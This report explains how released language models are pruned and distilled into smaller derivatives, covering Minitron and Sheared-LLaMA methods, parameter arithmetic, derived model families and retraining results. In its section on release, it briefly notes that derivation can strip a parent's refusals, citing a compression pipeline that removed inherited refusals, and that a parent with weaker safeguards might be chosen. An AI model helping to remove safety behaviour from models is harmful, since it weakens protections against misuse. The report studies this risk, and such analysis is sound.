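# Pruning and Distilling Released Large Language Models into Smaller Model Families

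## What it means to derive a smaller model from a released one

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some companies publish these weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove parts of the model and retrain the rest, which costs much less than building a smaller model from scratch. In August 2024 the chip maker Nvidia did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about 8 billion weights that Meta had released a month earlier. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes two resulting versions, each with 4.5 billion weights. Nvidia made all 32 layers narrower in one version, and removed 16 layers from the other while leaving the rest at full width. It then retrained both on 94 billion tokens (words or word fragments), whereas Meta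 had used 15 trillion for the original. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge, the narrower version scored 60.5 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

The larger model is the parent, and the smaller model made from it is the derivative. Anyone making or assessing a derivative needs to know how many fewer training tokens it takes than a model of the same size trained from scratch (from random weights), and whether it holds more hazardous knowledge than its size would predict. Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly by biological, chemical or cyber means. A derivative might hold more of it because it starts with what the parent learned from far more text than the derivative itself is trained on.

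### The parts of a model and the cost of training it

A model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama 3.1 has 128,256 entries. At each position in a text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry. A standard function turns the logits into the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. To write text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

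The weights, also called parameters, fill the matrices that do this computing. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token passes through the stack as a list of numbers whose length is the hidden dimension (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). A layer has two main parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, using several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, expanding the list to a larger intermediate dimension (14,336 in the same model) and shrinking it back. *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first derivations of this kind, which reduced the number of layers, the number of heads, the hidden dimension and the intermediate dimension.

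These dimensions determine the model's size of 4.5 billion parameters. A feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 176 million parameters, and an attention block has about 42 million. Thirty-two such layers make 7.0 billion. The tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back add 1.05 billion. Sreenivas and colleagues kept every layer and head but cut the hidden dimension to 3,072 and the intermediate dimension to 9,216, which reduces the total to 4.5 billion. The pruning ratio, the share of the parent's parameters that they removed, is therefore about 44 percent. More than four fifths of the removed parameters came from the feed-forward blocks.

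Training has two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens to make the model assign higher probability to the token that comes next. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training uses far less data and methods such as reinforcement learning and training on example answers to turn the pretrained "base" model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers can derive a smaller model from either a base model or a post-trained one. Nvidia started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but started with post-trained models for the later and larger models in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025).

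By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about twice as many operations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Retraining the 4.5-billion-parameter derivative on 94 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²¹. That estimate excludes the roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations needed to run the parent model forward over the same text, which Nvidia's method also requires.

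### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network. This report focuses on structured pruning, which removes whole components and leaves a smaller network that standard software can run. Unstructured pruning instead sets scattered individual weights to zero, so the matrices keep their shape. Structured pruning can make layers narrower (width pruning) or remove entire layers (depth pruning).

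Pruning substantially weakens a model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3 percent on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning where guessing scores 50 percent. Removing 16 layers lowered its score to 59.5 percent, and retraining raised it to 72.1 percent.

For the retraining, Nvidia used distillation: it trained the pruned model, called the student, to match the parent's probabilities for the next token. If p is the teacher's distribution over the vocabulary and q the student's, training reduces

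KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. Ordinary text supplies one correct token per position. A teacher also supplies the relative likelihood of all the others, so each position carries more information for the student. Nvidia's developer guide to the same derivation compares this to training with better labels.

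Distillation is typical but optional. Xia and colleagues pruned Llama 2 7B and retrained the smaller model by next-token prediction on 50 billion tokens, without a teacher.

### What falls outside the practice

Three other ways of adapting a model go by similar names, and a fourth uses distillation proper but starts somewhere else.

Quantization keeps all of a model's weights but stores each one in fewer bits. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, from September 2026, describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at 1.76 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. The model shrinks to 5.9 gigabytes but still has 27 billion parameters. Many laboratories also quantize the smaller models they derive, so download size is a poor guide to how much a model was pruned.

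Fine-tuning continues a model's training without changing its architecture. In the Llama-Nemotron family, Nvidia made the Super and Ultra models by shrinking larger Llama models, but it fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Nano without shrinking it.

A developer can also send prompts to a large model, collect the answers and fine-tune a smaller model on them. Many people call this distillation too, and it works with closed models, which their owners offer only through an interface. The student trains on only the tokens that the large model picked, whereas full distillation uses the teacher's whole probability distribution over tokens. In practice, that requires the teacher's weights, because the logits take up too much space to store, as the same Nvidia guide explains. For Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 94 billion tokens, they would come to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ numbers, or 24 petabytes at two bytes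 each. The teacher therefore has to run alongside the student throughout the retraining. Pruning also requires the weights, so an outsider can derive a model in the full sense only from a parent with open weights.

Some small models learn from a larger teacher's probabilities without inheriting any of its weights. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recipe with a trillion tokens of distillation from a larger Nemotron 3 model and no pruning step. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters from August 2026, may be another case. 凤凰网科技's *Meta发布新蒸馏版模型 扎克伯格谈开源竞争* (2026) describes it as a distilled version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and does not mention pruning. These models are similar to derived models, but evidence about them applies only partly to derived models.

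### Families derived so far

Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are derived models, although they look like ordinary small models. Meta pruned both from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step and used logits from the 8B and 70B models as training targets (*Llama 3.2*, 2024). The retraining was long, using up to 9 trillion tokens according to Nvidia's copy of the model card. Mistral retrained the small models described in *Ministral 3* (2026) on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. A short retraining run is therefore common for derived models, but the definition doesn't require one.

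Other laboratories have also made smaller models from larger ones. The Korean telecoms company KT reduced its own model in two rounds of width pruning, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has at least two derivatives from other firms. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its layers contain many sub-networks (experts), only a few of which process each token. Nvidia made an 88-billion-parameter derivative by removing a quarter of the experts. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) describes this model and compares it with another derivative, HyperNova 60B, from the Spanish compression firm Multiverse Computing.

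Nvidia has since derived smaller models mostly from its own larger ones. Hugging Face's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* describes a model that Nvidia pruned from one with 9 billion parameters. Two larger derivatives followed, *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) in July and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) in October.

| Derivative | Maker | Parent | Whose parent | Year of report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
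| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, 1.3B | Princeton | Llama 2 7B | Meta's | 2023 | Xia and colleagues |
| Minitron 8B, 4B | Nvidia | Nemotron 15B | its own | 2024 | Nvidia |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4.5B | Nvidia | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's | 2024 | Sreenivas and colleagues |
| MN-Minitron 8.4B | Nvidia | Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral's | 2024 | Sreenivas and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | its own | 2024 | Meta |
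| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B, Ultra 253B | Nvidia | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B | Meta's | 2025 | *Llama-Nemotron* |
| Ministral 3 14B, 8B, 3B | Mistral | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | its own | 2026 | *Ministral 3* |
| Mi:dm 2.0 Mini 2.3B | KT | Mi:dm 2.0 Base 11.5B | its own | 2026 | *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* |
| gpt-oss-puzzle 88B | Nvidia | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI's | 2026 | Bercovich and colleagues |
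| HyperNova 60B | Multiverse Computing | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI's | 2026 | Bercovich and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Nvidia | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | its own | 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle 75B | Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Super 121B | its own | 2026 | *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 120B | its own | 2026 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* |

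### One's own parent and another's release

A laboratory that prunes its own model still has that model's training data. KT drew its retraining data from the later part of the parent's pretraining data. For Bolt, Nvidia used a mix of 70 percent fine-tuning data from the parent and 30 percent pretraining data from its Nemotron line.

An outsider usually has to find a substitute. Xia and colleagues used RedPajama, an open replica of the data behind the first LLaMA, because Meta had not published the data for Llama 2. Sreenivas and colleagues found that their two parents made poor teachers on Nvidia's text, and so they first trained each parent on about 100 billion tokens of it, a step they call teacher correction. Bercovich and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B answer a large set of prompts and retrained on the answers. All of these workarounds produced usable models, so missing data seems to add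 cost and inconvenience without blocking the route. (Mistral NeMo is a borderline entry in the table. Mistral built it together with Nvidia, yet Sreenivas and colleagues had no access to its pretraining data.)

The two situations also differ in what the maker of the smaller model knows. The parent's developer can look up which documents it filtered out before pretraining and which hazard tests it ran, including unpublished ones. An outside laboratory has only the weights and whatever documentation came with them.

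### Why release matters

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. A company can restrict or switch off a model it serves through its own interface, but it cannot do this to copies that other people have downloaded, even if it takes down the official download page. A released parent model therefore stays available for pruning as long as somebody keeps a copy, and whoever prunes it need not tell the developer.

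So far, derived models have appeared fairly soon after their parents. According to Lambert's timeline, Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. Nvidia released a 4.5-billion-parameter derivative, which Meta publicised, within weeks and a 253-billion-parameter one about nine months later. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and *AI 模型參數減半更智慧 Multiverse Computing 新技術提升效能* (林, 2026) reports that Multiverse was still issuing improved versions of HyperNova a year later. No family in the table appeared several years after its parent, though nothing technical rules that out. Commercial developers have good reason to prefer recent parents, but someone who wanted a particular body of knowledge, or a parent with weaker safeguards, might well use an older one.

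The released models available as parents are also improving. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models had already achieved, and on December 3, 2026 put the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, at 93 days. Investors are also funding model compression. Multiverse, a compression startup, raised $570 million in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI model compression startup Multiverse raises $570M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

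A derivative can differ from its parent in behaviour as well as size, sometimes on purpose. In September 2026 Multiverse Computing put its coding model Quasar through its compression pipeline again and removed the political refusals that the model had inherited from its base. *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* lists this change among the improvements. Official testing may not keep up with such changes. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to two people cited in a Reuters report that 凤凰网科技 relayed.

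## Choosing which parts of the network to remove

A developer who wants to prune an 8-billion-parameter model to 4.5 billion parameters has to choose how many layers, attention heads and channels the smaller model will have, and then which of the parent's to keep. A channel is one position in the lists of numbers that pass through the network. All layers share the same hidden channels, while each feed-forward block has its own intermediate channels, or neurons.

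Nvidia's Minitron method runs sample text through the parent, measures how active each component is and deletes the least active ones. Princeton's Sheared-LLaMA method instead attaches a switch to every component and determines through further training which switches to turn off.

### Minitron: ranking components by activity

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, developed the Minitron method on Nvidia's own Nemotron-4 15B. They cite earlier work that found weight size a poor guide to importance in language models, so they did not simply delete the smallest weights. Gradients can be used to estimate how much the loss would rise without each component, where the loss is the average of −log p and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. But computing gradients requires a backward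 pass, which takes a lot of memory in a large model, so they used only forward passes. They ran 1,024 random samples of the training data through the parent model and recorded the activations, the numbers that each component outputs.

The scores for head i, neuron i and hidden channel i are:

F_head(i) = Σ ‖ Attn(X·W_Q,i , X·W_K,i , X·W_V,i) ‖₂

F_neuron(i) = Σ X·(W₁,i)ᵀ

F_channel(i) = Σ LN(X)_i

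X is the input to the block, and the sums run over all samples and all token positions. A head's score is the length of the vector it outputs. W₁,i is the row of weights that feeds neuron i, so a neuron's score is its activation. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers entering each block, and a hidden channel's score is its value after that step.

A plain sum works poorly in practice, so the team tried nine ways of combining the numbers. They settled on taking the mean absolute value across the positions in each sample, then the square root of the summed squares across samples. A channel with mean absolute activations of 3 and 4 in two samples would score √(9 + 16) = 5. When they cut the 15B model to an 8B shape without retraining, this rule gave a loss of 7.18, compared with 10.55 for the worst of the nine. They then added up the scores across layers. Hidden channels need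 some such total because all layers share them, so a channel must be kept or removed in every layer at once.

Many later methods have the same structure, which *ReCal* (2026) writes in general form. They average the calibration tokens' contributions to each channel, then keep the k channels with the highest averages. Methods differ in what they count as a contribution. FLAP uses the variance of a channel's activation, multiplied by the squared size of the weights applied to it, so a channel that is large but nearly constant scores low. ReCal changes how much each token counts towards the average. Any such average depends on the calibration text. A component that is active only on a rare subject adds little to an average over random samples, so in principle these scores could favour removing specialised knowledge, including hazardous knowledge. This is a conjecture, and a low average doesn't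 show that the knowledge is stored only in that component.

Layers need a different measure. Each layer adds its output to the running list of numbers, so if a developer deletes the layer, the list simply passes through unchanged. One score, Block Importance, measures how much a layer changes the direction of that list:

BI(i) = 1 − average of [ X_i · X_i+1 / ( ‖X_i‖ ‖X_i+1‖ ) ]

X_i is the layer's input and X_i+1 its output. A layer that hardly changes the direction of its input scores close to zero. A single forward pass over the samples is enough to score every layer. The slower alternative is to remove each layer on its own and measure the loss without it. Muralidharan and colleagues removed 16 of 32 layers by each measure and retrained briefly. The loss-based choice gave a slightly lower loss, 2.155 against 2.177 for Block Importance. Sreenivas and colleagues later dropped Block Importance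 and compared loss with accuracy on the Winogrande task.

After ranking the parts, a developer removes a neuron by deleting its input and output weights. In Llama's feed-forward block, this removes a row from two matrices and a column from the third. Removing a hidden channel means deleting its row or column from every matrix in the network, including the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. When removing attention heads, Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced the output of some remaining heads with 2 × (own output) − (output of a removed head), which improved accuracy.

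They also tested whether to cut the hidden dimension in stages, recomputing the scores after each partial cut. With one, two and four stages, the loss straight after pruning was 5.43, 5.55 and 5.24, but after 1.8 billion retraining tokens it was 1.92 in all three cases. Scoring once is therefore enough, at least for that dimension.

### Sheared-LLaMA: learning what to remove

Xia and colleagues multiplied the output of each component of Llama 2 7B by a mask variable, where 1 keeps the component and 0 removes it. The model has 32 layers, 4,096 hidden channels, 32 heads per layer and 11,008 neurons per layer, so there are about 357,000 masks.

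Training works by small adjustments, and a switch with only two positions can't be adjusted slightly. The team therefore drew each mask from what is called a hard concrete distribution:

s = sigmoid( [ log(u / (1 − u)) + log α ] / 0.83 )

z = min( 1, max( 0, 1.2·s − 0.1 ) )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and α is the quantity that training adjusts. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it. As a result, z is often exactly 0 or 1, but the probability of each still changes smoothly with α.

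On its own, this would give no control over the final shape. Xia and colleagues wanted a specific one, so they added a penalty for each dimension. For the heads in one layer it is:

L_head = λ·(Σz − H_T) + φ·(Σz − H_T)²

H_T is the target number of heads, and λ and φ are Lagrange multipliers, adjustable weights on the penalty. The 2.7-billion-parameter model was to have 20 heads per layer. If the masks in a layer add up to 26, the penalty is 6λ + 36φ. The full objective is:

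min over θ, z; max over λ, φ: L(θ, z) + Σ_j (L_head,j + L_int,j) + L_layer + L_hidden

θ stands for the model's weights, L(θ, z) is the ordinary next-token loss of the masked network, the sum runs over layers, and the other terms are the same kind of penalty for neurons, layers and hidden channels. Training lowers this total by changing weights and masks, and at the same time raises it by changing the multipliers. While a layer has too many heads, the multipliers keep growing, and so does the cost of the surplus. Eventually the masks reach the target. Among selections with the right shape, the next-token loss favours those that predict text well.

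Xia and colleagues copied their target shapes from existing small models, reasoning that the designers of those models had already tuned them. Every layer gets the same number of heads and neurons. An earlier method, CoFiPruning, let layers differ and reached a better perplexity at 2.7 billion parameters (7.0 against 7.7), but the uneven model generated 37 tokens a second and the even one 43. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among seven tokens. Xia and colleagues estimated that about half a billion extra retraining tokens would close the perplexity gap. This retraining is needed only once, and the model remains faster whenever it is used.

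The mask phase used 0.4 billion tokens and ran roughly five times slower than ordinary training. The reported throughput figures suggest it still took far less compute than retraining. At 15,000 tokens a second on 8 GPUs, the phase takes about 7 hours, or 59 GPU-hours. Retraining the 2.7B model on 50 billion tokens, at 77,000 tokens a second on 16 GPUs, takes about 2,900 GPU-hours.

A longer pruning phase helps somewhat. Xia and colleagues raised the pruning share from 0.2 billion to 1.6 billion tokens while holding the total near 5 billion, and the perplexity after retraining fell from 7.46 to 7.08. However, if each pruning token takes as much compute as five ordinary ones, the second run used about twice the compute of the first, so part of the gain may come from the extra compute.

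Minitron's scoring needs no backward pass and takes even less compute. A re-implementation in *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 samples of 8,192 tokens each, or 8.4 million tokens, about a fiftieth of what Sheared-LLaMA used. Muralidharan and colleagues object to learned masks because of their demands on memory, compute and data. This objection seems weak for a 7B parent, because the mask phase takes such a small share of the total. It would be stronger for a parent with hundreds of billions of parameters, because the mask phase has to train the whole parent.

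### Counting the parameters

Nvidia's two derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size despite their different shapes. A formula explains this using only the number of layers L, the hidden dimension h and the intermediate dimension m.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads with 128 numbers each, so the query matrix is h by 4,096, and the output matrix has the same number of entries. The 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are h by 1,024 each. Attention therefore takes 10,240 × h parameters per layer. The feed-forward matrices take 3 × h × m, and the two token tables 128,256 × h each. In total:

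P = L × h × (10,240 + 3m) + 2 × 128,256 × h

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Width-pruned | Depth-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (L) | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Hidden dimension (h) | 4,096 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Intermediate dimension (m) | 14,336 | 9,216 | 14,336 |
| Attention, per layer | 41.9 million | 31.5 million | 41.9 million |
| Feed-forward, per layer | 176.2 million | 84.9 million | 176.2 million |
| All layers | 6.98 billion | 3.72 billion | 3.49 billion |
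| Token tables | 1.05 billion | 0.79 billion | 1.05 billion |
| Total | 8.03 billion | 4.51 billion | 4.54 billion |

The formula leaves out the normalisation weights, which number only a few hundred thousand. Removing half the layers removes only 43 percent of the parameters, because the token tables are unchanged. Xu and colleagues label both shapes a "50%" pruning ratio, which is only approximate. In the width-pruned model, the attention layers have fewer parameters even though all 32 heads remain, because each head now reads and writes a shorter list of numbers.

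Many network shapes can fit the same parameter budget. For their Sheared-LLaMA run, Xu and colleagues listed ten layouts of about 4.5 billion parameters, ranging from 16 heads with 11,008 neurons per layer to 32 heads with 7,552. Muralidharan and colleagues chose among 15 candidates for their 8B model by briefly retraining each one. Later Nvidia derivatives rely on much larger searches, which are covered in a section below.

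### Narrower layers or fewer layers

Muralidharan and colleagues cut Nemotron-4 15B to roughly 8 billion parameters in several ways and retrained each version on about 1.8 billion tokens. They measured each version's KL divergence from the parent's predictions before and after retraining, and its loss on held-out text after retraining. Lower is better for both measures.

| Components removed | KL before retraining | KL after | Loss after |
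|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Layers, heads, neurons and hidden channels | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
| Heads, neurons and hidden channels | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
| Layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |

The version that lost heads, neurons and hidden channels started behind both the version that kept its hidden channels and the one that also lost some layers, but it finished ahead of both. It passed the version that also lost layers within about 200 training steps, or 0.8 billion tokens.

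Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that width pruning beats depth pruning "but only after retraining". Their results support a narrower claim, that retraining reverses the ranking of pure width pruning and a mixture of width and depth pruning. Removing only layers was worst both before and after retraining. Pure width pruning finished ahead of the mixture by only 0.013 in loss, or about 1.3 percent in perplexity, which could easily be noise. The gap to the layers-only version was about 11 percent, even though that version had more parameters (9.4 billion against 7.7 billion). The evidence against pure depth pruning is therefore much stronger than the evidence against mixing.

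When Sreenivas and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B, the width-pruned model had a lower loss than the depth-pruned one from the start and kept that lead. After retraining, the width-pruned model scored 60.5 percent on MMLU and the depth-pruned model 58.7. The gap was much wider on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at 41.2 percent against 16.8. Fine-tuning both models to follow instructions narrowed the GSM8K gap to 79.8 against 71.1, and the depth-pruned model then scored slightly higher on MMLU, 61.2 to 59.9. Removing layers seems to hurt multi-step reasoning more than recall, and some of the lost reasoning comes back with further training.

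*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that read both images and text. Width pruning consistently beat layer removal when the models were not retrained. At a 15 percent pruning ratio on the Bunny model, the advantage was 2.2 percent overall but 31.5 percent on tasks where the model had to write its answer. The paper attributes the damage from removing layers partly to misalignment, since the layer after a removed one receives input unlike anything it saw in training, and partly to the loss of depth itself.

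Depth pruning has a clear advantage in speed. On an Nvidia H100, the depth-pruned Llama handled 2.7 times as many requests per second as the parent, and the width-pruned one 1.8 times as many. Layers run one after another, so removing half of them halves the number of sequential steps, while making them narrower leaves that number unchanged. The depth-pruned model also stores half as many keys and values for each token of context. A developer who mainly needs fast responses might reasonably accept the lower scores.

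The evidence on combining depth and width pruning is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that the combination gave a better trade-off than either method alone, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues found a small advantage for width pruning. The difference may be because the 2026 paper trained models for particular tasks. Both Nvidia teams also limit their advice, and Muralidharan and colleagues recommend width pruning only for models of up to about 15 billion parameters. The findings on attention are more consistent. The scaling-law paper found that concentrating the cuts on attention heads, or on the keys and values they share, badly reduced the accuracy that distillation could recover. Sreenivas and colleagues likewise got better results by keeping every head and cutting the hidden and intermediate dimensions.

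### Which layers to drop

It matters whether the removed layers are next to each other. Sreenivas and colleagues tried two ways of removing 16 layers from Llama 3.1 8B. They removed either the 16 layers that individually scored as least important, regardless of position, or a single contiguous block. Removing scattered layers gave the lower loss on held-out text, but Winogrande accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing, compared with 0.595 after removing the block. The gap persisted through retraining, and they chose to remove the block.

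The paper describes the block as layers 16 to 31, but the numbering is worth checking before repeating the work. The paper's figures count from 1, so this range would leave the 32nd and final layer in place. The command in an Nvidia tutorial lists the same numbers but counts from 0, so it removes the last 16 layers. The difference may be important because the paper found that the first and last layers matter most to the loss.

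Removing layers gradually worked worse than removing them together when Muralidharan and colleagues cut 16 layers from Nemotron-4 15B. The gradual run, which removed one layer at a time and distilled after each removal, did worse even though it used 86.4 billion retraining tokens, compared with 30.2 billion for removing all 16 at once. The gradual run also showed how many layers the model could lose before its scores fell. MMLU scores held up until 26 of the 32 layers remained and dropped sharply at 20. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, began to slip below 31 layers and dropped sharply at 25.

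### The damage straight after pruning

Xu and colleagues applied several pruning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the pruned models before any retraining, then again after retraining on 50 billion tokens without a teacher. All four pruned models below have about 4.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy is the average over eight multiple-choice tests.

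| Method | Perplexity after pruning | Accuracy after pruning | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.8 | 74.0% | |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 13.3 | 59.2% | 8.3 |
| FLAP | 34.2 | 42.3% | 7.8 |
| Minitron width | 182 | 37.9% | 7.5 |
| Minitron depth | 600 | 35.4% | 8.6 |

Guessing would average about 34 percent on these tests, so both Minitron models were performing close to chance before retraining. After retraining, Minitron width rose from third to first, Sheared-LLaMA fell from first to third, FLAP stayed second, and Minitron depth stayed last.

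Xu and colleagues found a more extreme case with a second parent model, which they trained themselves on 200 billion tokens. Minitron width pruning raised its perplexity from 9.0 to 36,761, while depth pruning raised it to 364. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, the width-pruned model reached 9.0 and the depth-pruned model reached 9.4. Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity immediately after pruning is "a poor predictor" of final quality.

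One reason is that a comparison straight after pruning compares a partly retrained model with one that has had no retraining. Sheared-LLaMA trains the weights while it learns the masks, so the model has already begun to recover by the time the masks are final. Minitron deletes components and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

Another possible explanation is that some severe damage is easy to repair. Removing hidden channels changes the input to every block in the network, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues suggest that in the 36,761 case this left the running list of numbers badly scaled. The surviving weights may still hold most of what they held before, in which case fairly small, coordinated adjustments would make them usable again. The Nemotron results fit this explanation, since the model started out worse but ended up better when hidden channels were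 cut as well as heads and neurons. Removing half the layers is probably harder to repair, because the remaining layers have to learn to do without the missing processing steps.

Perplexity is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide the loss of a particular ability. The scattered layers in the Winogrande comparison are one example. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) gives another. When the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was pruned to different degrees, its ability to follow instructions deteriorated earlier than its other abilities.

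The final ranking in the table is also uncertain, partly because Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once. The width-pruned version of their own parent model reached a perplexity of 8.0 with 30 billion retraining tokens but a worse 9.0 with 50 billion. More training shouldn't make a model worse, so differences of up to a point between methods may not mean much. They also chose the FLAP and Sheared-LLaMA layouts by loss straight after pruning, a kind of measure they found unreliable, whereas the Minitron width layout came from Nvidia's published model. FLAP and Sheared-LLaMA might have done better with better layouts.

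Early loss is still useful for narrower comparisons. When Muralidharan and colleagues compared two scoring rules for the same target shape, the rule with the lower initial loss was still ahead after 1.8 billion retraining tokens. In Xia and colleagues' test of longer mask phases, the ranking was also the same before and after retraining, although the spread in perplexity shrank from about 5 points to 0.4. Candidates with different shapes need some retraining before they can be compared. The rankings of the candidates for Minitron 8B changed considerably during the first 300 or so training steps, about 1.4 billion tokens, and then settled.

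## Retraining the pruned model with the original as teacher

A freshly pruned model often scores close to chance. How much ability it regains during retraining depends on what it learns to imitate, the text used, and the choice of teacher.

### The distillation loss

Distillation pulls the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "She poured a cup of". The table uses invented probabilities, and its last two columns show how far each method pushes the student's logits up or down if the next word in the text is "coffee".

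| Token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p · ln(p/q) | Push from distillation | Push from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.416 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The KL divergence is the sum of the fourth column, 0.277. Distillation pushes each logit by p − q, so it raises "tea", lowers "milk" and leaves "coffee" unchanged. Ordinary training uses "coffee" as the only right answer, so it lowers "tea" even though "tea" is the most likely word. These updates average out to sensible probabilities, but only after the student has trained on many similar sentences.

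This is the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the loss is large when the student neglects a token the teacher rates as likely. The reverse version swaps p and q, and gives 0.347 in the example. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two on a depth-pruned 8B model. Forward KL led to a loss of 2.155 on held-out text and reverse KL to 2.665, a perplexity about two thirds higher. In tests on an older Nvidia model, adding the ordinary next-token loss to forward KL made the result slightly worse (2.117 against 2.107). *Ministral 3* reports that Mistral also got better results from forward KL alone than from weighted mixtures of it and the next-token loss. Both companies therefore ignore the word that actually comes next and use the retraining text only to supply contexts in which the student copies the teacher.

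Muralidharan and colleagues found no benefit from sharpening or flattening both distributions before comparing them, or from keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens. Keeping 100 or fewer clearly hurt accuracy, while longer lists matched the full vocabulary. Longer lists may still be useful to someone who wants to store the teacher's output instead of running the teacher throughout training. If 1,000 tokens per position were enough, the 24 petabytes estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 would shrink to roughly half a petabyte.

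A student can also learn to match the teacher's intermediate states, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. The full loss that Muralidharan and colleagues considered is:

L = L_next-token + L_logits + α · L_states

A pruned student's hidden-state vectors may be shorter than the teacher's, so training also learns a matrix that maps them to the teacher's length. The weight α on the hidden-state loss is L_logits / L_states, recomputed during training to keep the two loss terms equal in size. Matching the layers two places before the end of each network helped most, probably because the final layers are highly specialised.

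The extra terms did not improve models that had kept most of their layers. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore recommend using logits alone for those models, and adding intermediate states and token embeddings for models that have lost many layers. Sreenivas and colleagues nevertheless used logits alone for the version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost half its layers. They may have done so because NVIDIA's NeMo software supported only the logit loss, according to the NVIDIA tutorial. As a result, the model may have recovered less than it could have.

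### What pruning and distillation each contribute

Muralidharan and colleagues trained several models of about 4 billion parameters to separate the two effects. Guessing scores 25 percent on both tests.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from 15B | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
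| Pruned from 15B | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Starting from pruned weights accounts for nearly all of the gain on HellaSwag, while distillation accounts for nearly all of the gain on MMLU. A pruned model trained without a teacher still scored around chance on MMLU after 150 billion tokens.

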